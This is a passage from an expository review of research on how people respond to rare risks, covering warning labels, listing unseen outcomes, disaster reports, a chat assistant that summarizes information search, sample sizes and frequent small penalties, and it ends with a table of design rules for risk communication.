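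Data on a real drug fit these results. After the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest warning for cisapride, a drug for digestive complaints, use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. But repeat users had presumably found the drug helpful, so they had more to lose by stopping. They may also have paid less attention to the label. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* reports that people familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or follow its warnings.

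A strict warning may backfire once someone ignores it. In *When Communications Collide With Recipients' Actions* (Albarracín, Cohen and Kumkale, 2003), people read a message that either opposed drinking an alcohol-like product or recommended moderation. The messages had the same effect on people who didn't try the product, but among those who did, the message opposing any use led to stronger intentions to use it again than the moderation message did. One explanation is that people who have just gone against a warning infer from their own behaviour that they like the product.

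### Listing outcomes that people have not met

A description can also supply a specific piece of information that someone's experience lacks. In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* (Hadar and Fox, 2009), 111 students drew ten times from each button in the six problems from 2004. The buttons then showed half of the students only the outcomes they had drawn, and showed the other half every possible outcome but no probabilities.

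The table shows how many people chose the option that the rare outcome favours in the three problems with the rarest outcomes. That option was either a sure loss of 3, which avoided the risk of losing 32, or the option that could win 32.

| Rare outcome | Never drawn, not listed | Never drawn, but listed | Drawn at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 32 (.1) | 1 of 16 (6%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 48 of 69 (70%) |
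| Winning 32 (.1) | 1 of 22 (5%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Winning 32 (.025) | 4 of 42 (10%) | 23 of 34 (68%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Learning from a few words on a button that an outcome was possible changed students' choices almost as much as drawing that outcome, though the choices were hypothetical.

The effect may also be too large. People who had drawn ten times without seeing the 32 couldn't tell how rare it was, since ten such draws are compatible with any probability up to about 26%. They chose the option with the 32 about as often when the 32 had a 2.5% chance of appearing as when it had a 10% chance. A label that names a frightening side effect without its rate could therefore make people avoid a treatment that would help them.

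People can also learn from a complete list that no other outcomes are possible. In an earlier experiment that Hadar and Fox describe, 28% of people chose a button that always paid 3 over one that paid 4 or 0 when neither button was labeled. When every outcome was listed, 60% chose the 3, presumably because they now believed it was certain.

### News of disasters elsewhere

Reports of other people's misfortunes can make people less cautious about a rare risk. *Disaster reporting may encourage people to live in riskier places* (Newell, 2015) describes experiments with the simulated villages. Some people learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house, some learned about every house in their village, and some learned about all the villages. The last group took the most risk. Newell's explanation is that full reports mostly showed people that nothing bad had happened.

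This finding is doubtful, however. The original team later repeated the comparison between news of one village and news of all villages, with 242 people and a plan registered in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the increase in risk taking did not appear. The two original experiments each used only 60 people for this comparison, so the replication deserves more weight. Marking damaged houses on the map for 50 rounds also made no clear difference.

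*Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) reports three experiments in which repeated summaries of past outcomes made people underweight rare events more. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each round, about 99 of every 100 reports will be good news, so regular updates can add to the safe experience that a warning is supposed to counteract.

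The extent of a disaster also affects how people respond. In the pooled village experiments, 52% of people left their village after their first disaster when disasters destroyed about 90 of its 100 houses, compared with 28% when they destroyed about nine. People's own loss and their risk in later rounds were the same in both cases.

Newell suggests reporting how many disasters have occurred over a long period, such as "ten events between 1950 and 2000", but the village experiments did not test this. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) discuss a similar approach, stating the chance of at least one loss over many years. For example, a flood with a 1% annual probability has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years (1 − .99³⁰). They think such figures could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but leave open whether the effect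 lasts.

### An assistant that summarizes the search

Other aids try to improve the search itself. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested SERA, a chat assistant built on the language model GPT-4o mini. People chose between two options, such as two apartments. Each click on an option revealed one statement about it, and people could stop at any time. They could type notes into SERA and ask it to summarize them. After each summary, SERA asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know.

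The summaries came in two forms. A gist summary gave the overall meaning, for example that one apartment suited someone who wanted to live near campus. A verbatim summary kept details such as the rent and the length of the walk. A third group had no assistant. Everyone made three decisions, in which the most important statements came first, after a run of less important ones, or in random order.

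Quan and Chin ran two experiments, each with 54 people in the final analysis. The first used familiar choices about apartments, shares and medicines, and SERA improved accuracy mainly when the statements came in random order. The second used less familiar choices, such as an unusual pet, and required people to spend points on information. They started each decision with 120 points, spent 3 on each statement, and earned 50 for choosing the better option, plus a small bonus for identifying the most important statements.

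The main results of the second experiment were:

| Measure | SERA compared with no assistant | Gist compared with verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | About 18 percentage points more, with the largest gain in random order | No overall difference, but gist did better in random order |
| Statements read | About 9 more | Not reported separately |
| Confidence (seven-point scale) | Not reported separately | About 0.7 points higher with gist |
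| Stopped within the recommended range | Not reported | 44% and 42%, no significant difference |

(The first two differences are estimates from a statistical model and assume that it scales the comparison between groups in the usual way.)

Reading nine more statements lowered the score by about 28 points, while an 18-percentage-point rise in accuracy added only 9 points on average (.18 × 50). The bonus may have made up some of the difference, but under the experiment's scoring, people with SERA probably read more than was worthwhile. Quan and Chin defined a recommended range for two of the three orders, starting at five statements and ending where more reading no longer improved accuracy. Only about 15% of SERA users stopped before this range, while 42% went past it.

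Quan and Chin suggest that gist summaries help people avoid reading too much, but stopping did not differ significantly in either experiment. People were more confident with gist summaries, but that isn't clearly an advantage, since more confident people earned fewer points (r = −.42). The design also can't show which part of SERA helped, because SERA combined taking notes, reading summaries and answering questions.

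The experiment's most important limitation for rare events is its task, in which the statements described features of the options and no option had a rare outcome that a reader might miss. SERA also summarized only what people had written down, so it could not alert them to something they had never seen. The experiment supports helping people organize a search, but it doesn't show that a prompt makes people search long enough to find a rare harm.

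### Minimum samples and what remains unseen

A program could require more draws. In the Basel experiment with 100 compulsory draws, fewer people missed the rare event, but more than half of the description–experience gap remained. The required number also has to suit the rarity of the event. Thirty draws give a 96% chance of seeing an outcome with probability .1, but a 26% chance if the probability is .01.

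Showing people their past draws may even give them a stopping point, as it did for the many people in Kopsacheilis's experiment who stopped exactly when their history table was full. A designer who provides 20 empty boxes may therefore unintentionally suggest that 20 draws are enough.

Quan and Chin propose telling people how likely further search is to change which option looks better, but they have not tested the idea. When outcomes are rare, a program can't calculate this likelihood from the draws alone, because a sample without the rare outcome may show no variation. It also needs outside information about what else could happen.

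With that information, the program can explain what a sample with no losses means. After 20 wins on the button that pays 1 point but may lose 200, it could display: "You have seen no large loss. If 1 draw in 100 lost 200 points, 82 in 100 people would see no loss in 20 draws." The button is worse than getting nothing, on average, if it loses more often than once in 201 draws. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 600 wins in a row. Few people will draw that often, so if the loss rate is known, the program should show it instead of urging them to continue.

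### Frequent small penalties

Authorities can sometimes change what people experience instead of giving them more information. Erev argues that when people learn from experience, a small, certain fine deters them better than a rare, severe one, because those who break a rule and escape the fine soon act as if it won't happen to them. Choices based on descriptions might suggest the opposite. When Kahneman and Tversky described a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, 83% of people preferred the sure loss.

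The small-samples model of repeated choice shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose breaking a rule gains 3 points and the average fine is 5, so obeying is always better in the long run. A person recalls five past violations and breaks the rule again if they were profitable on average:

| Fine | Chance of a fine | Breaks the rule again |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | 0% |
| 10 | .5 | 19% |
| 50 | .1 | 59% |
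| 5,000 | .001 | 99.5% |

In a field study that Erev and Marx describe, researchers asked exam supervisors to delay drawing up a seating map, which could serve as evidence for harsh punishment later. Instead, the supervisors moved students to the front row if they seemed to be looking around. Moving took each student about a minute, and cheating fell. Erev and Marx also compare two policies for encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. Lotteries for vaccinated people did not succeed, while requiring unvaccinated people to take time-consuming tests before entering public places appears to have worked better. This comparison is weaker evidence because the policies differed in much more than how often people felt their effects.

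Frequent enforcement requires frequent detection, which can be expensive. It may also catch more innocent people if supervisors act on suspicion, although losing a minute in an exam does them little harm. The penalty must also cover more dangerous alternatives. In the experiments by Yakobi and colleagues, a high tax on a moderate risk led many people to take a greater, untaxed risk.

### Design rules

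In this table, "tested" means an experiment varied the feature and measured what people chose or did. "Inferred" means the rule follows from related findings or arithmetic, and a designer should test it before relying on it.

| Rule | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the rare outcome, even if the user has not met it | Listing it raised choices of the option it favours from 5–10% to 54–68% (Hadar and Fox) | Tested with hypothetical gambles |
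| Give its rate beside it | Without a rate, people responded about equally to probabilities of .025 and .1 (Hadar and Fox) | Inferred |
| Warn people just before their first decision | Later risk taking was 25 to 27 points lower than after a late warning (Barron and colleagues) | Tested with small money gambles |
| Restate the rate at later decisions, and avoid a stream of "nothing happened" reports | Stated odds lost influence with feedback (Erev and Marx); repeated summaries increased underweighting (Yechiam and colleagues) | Harm from summaries tested, with mixed results; restating the rate inferred |
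| State the risk over the whole period of exposure | A yearly risk of 1% becomes 26% over 30 years | Inferred; any effect may fade |
| Show the sample size and which rates a clean sample leaves open | Twenty draws miss a 1-in-100 event 82% of the time | Inferred |
| Match any minimum sample to the rarity of the event, or give the rate instead | A 95% chance of seeing an event takes about 3/p draws | Larger samples tested; matching inferred |
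| Summarize long searches, but make the cost of continuing visible | SERA improved accuracy but led people to read more than seemed worthwhile (Quan and Chin) | Summaries tested without rare outcomes; showing the cost inferred |
| Use small, frequent penalties where detection is practical | Moving students during exams reduced cheating (Erev and Marx) | Tested in exams; inferred elsewhere |

A note based on these rules for a patient who has taken a drug for three months without trouble might read, "Each year, about 1 in 1,000 people who take this drug have serious bleeding. Three months without bleeding does not show that your risk is lower." The first sentence gives the harm, its rate and the period. The second addresses the patient's own experience, which standard leaflets usually don't mention.
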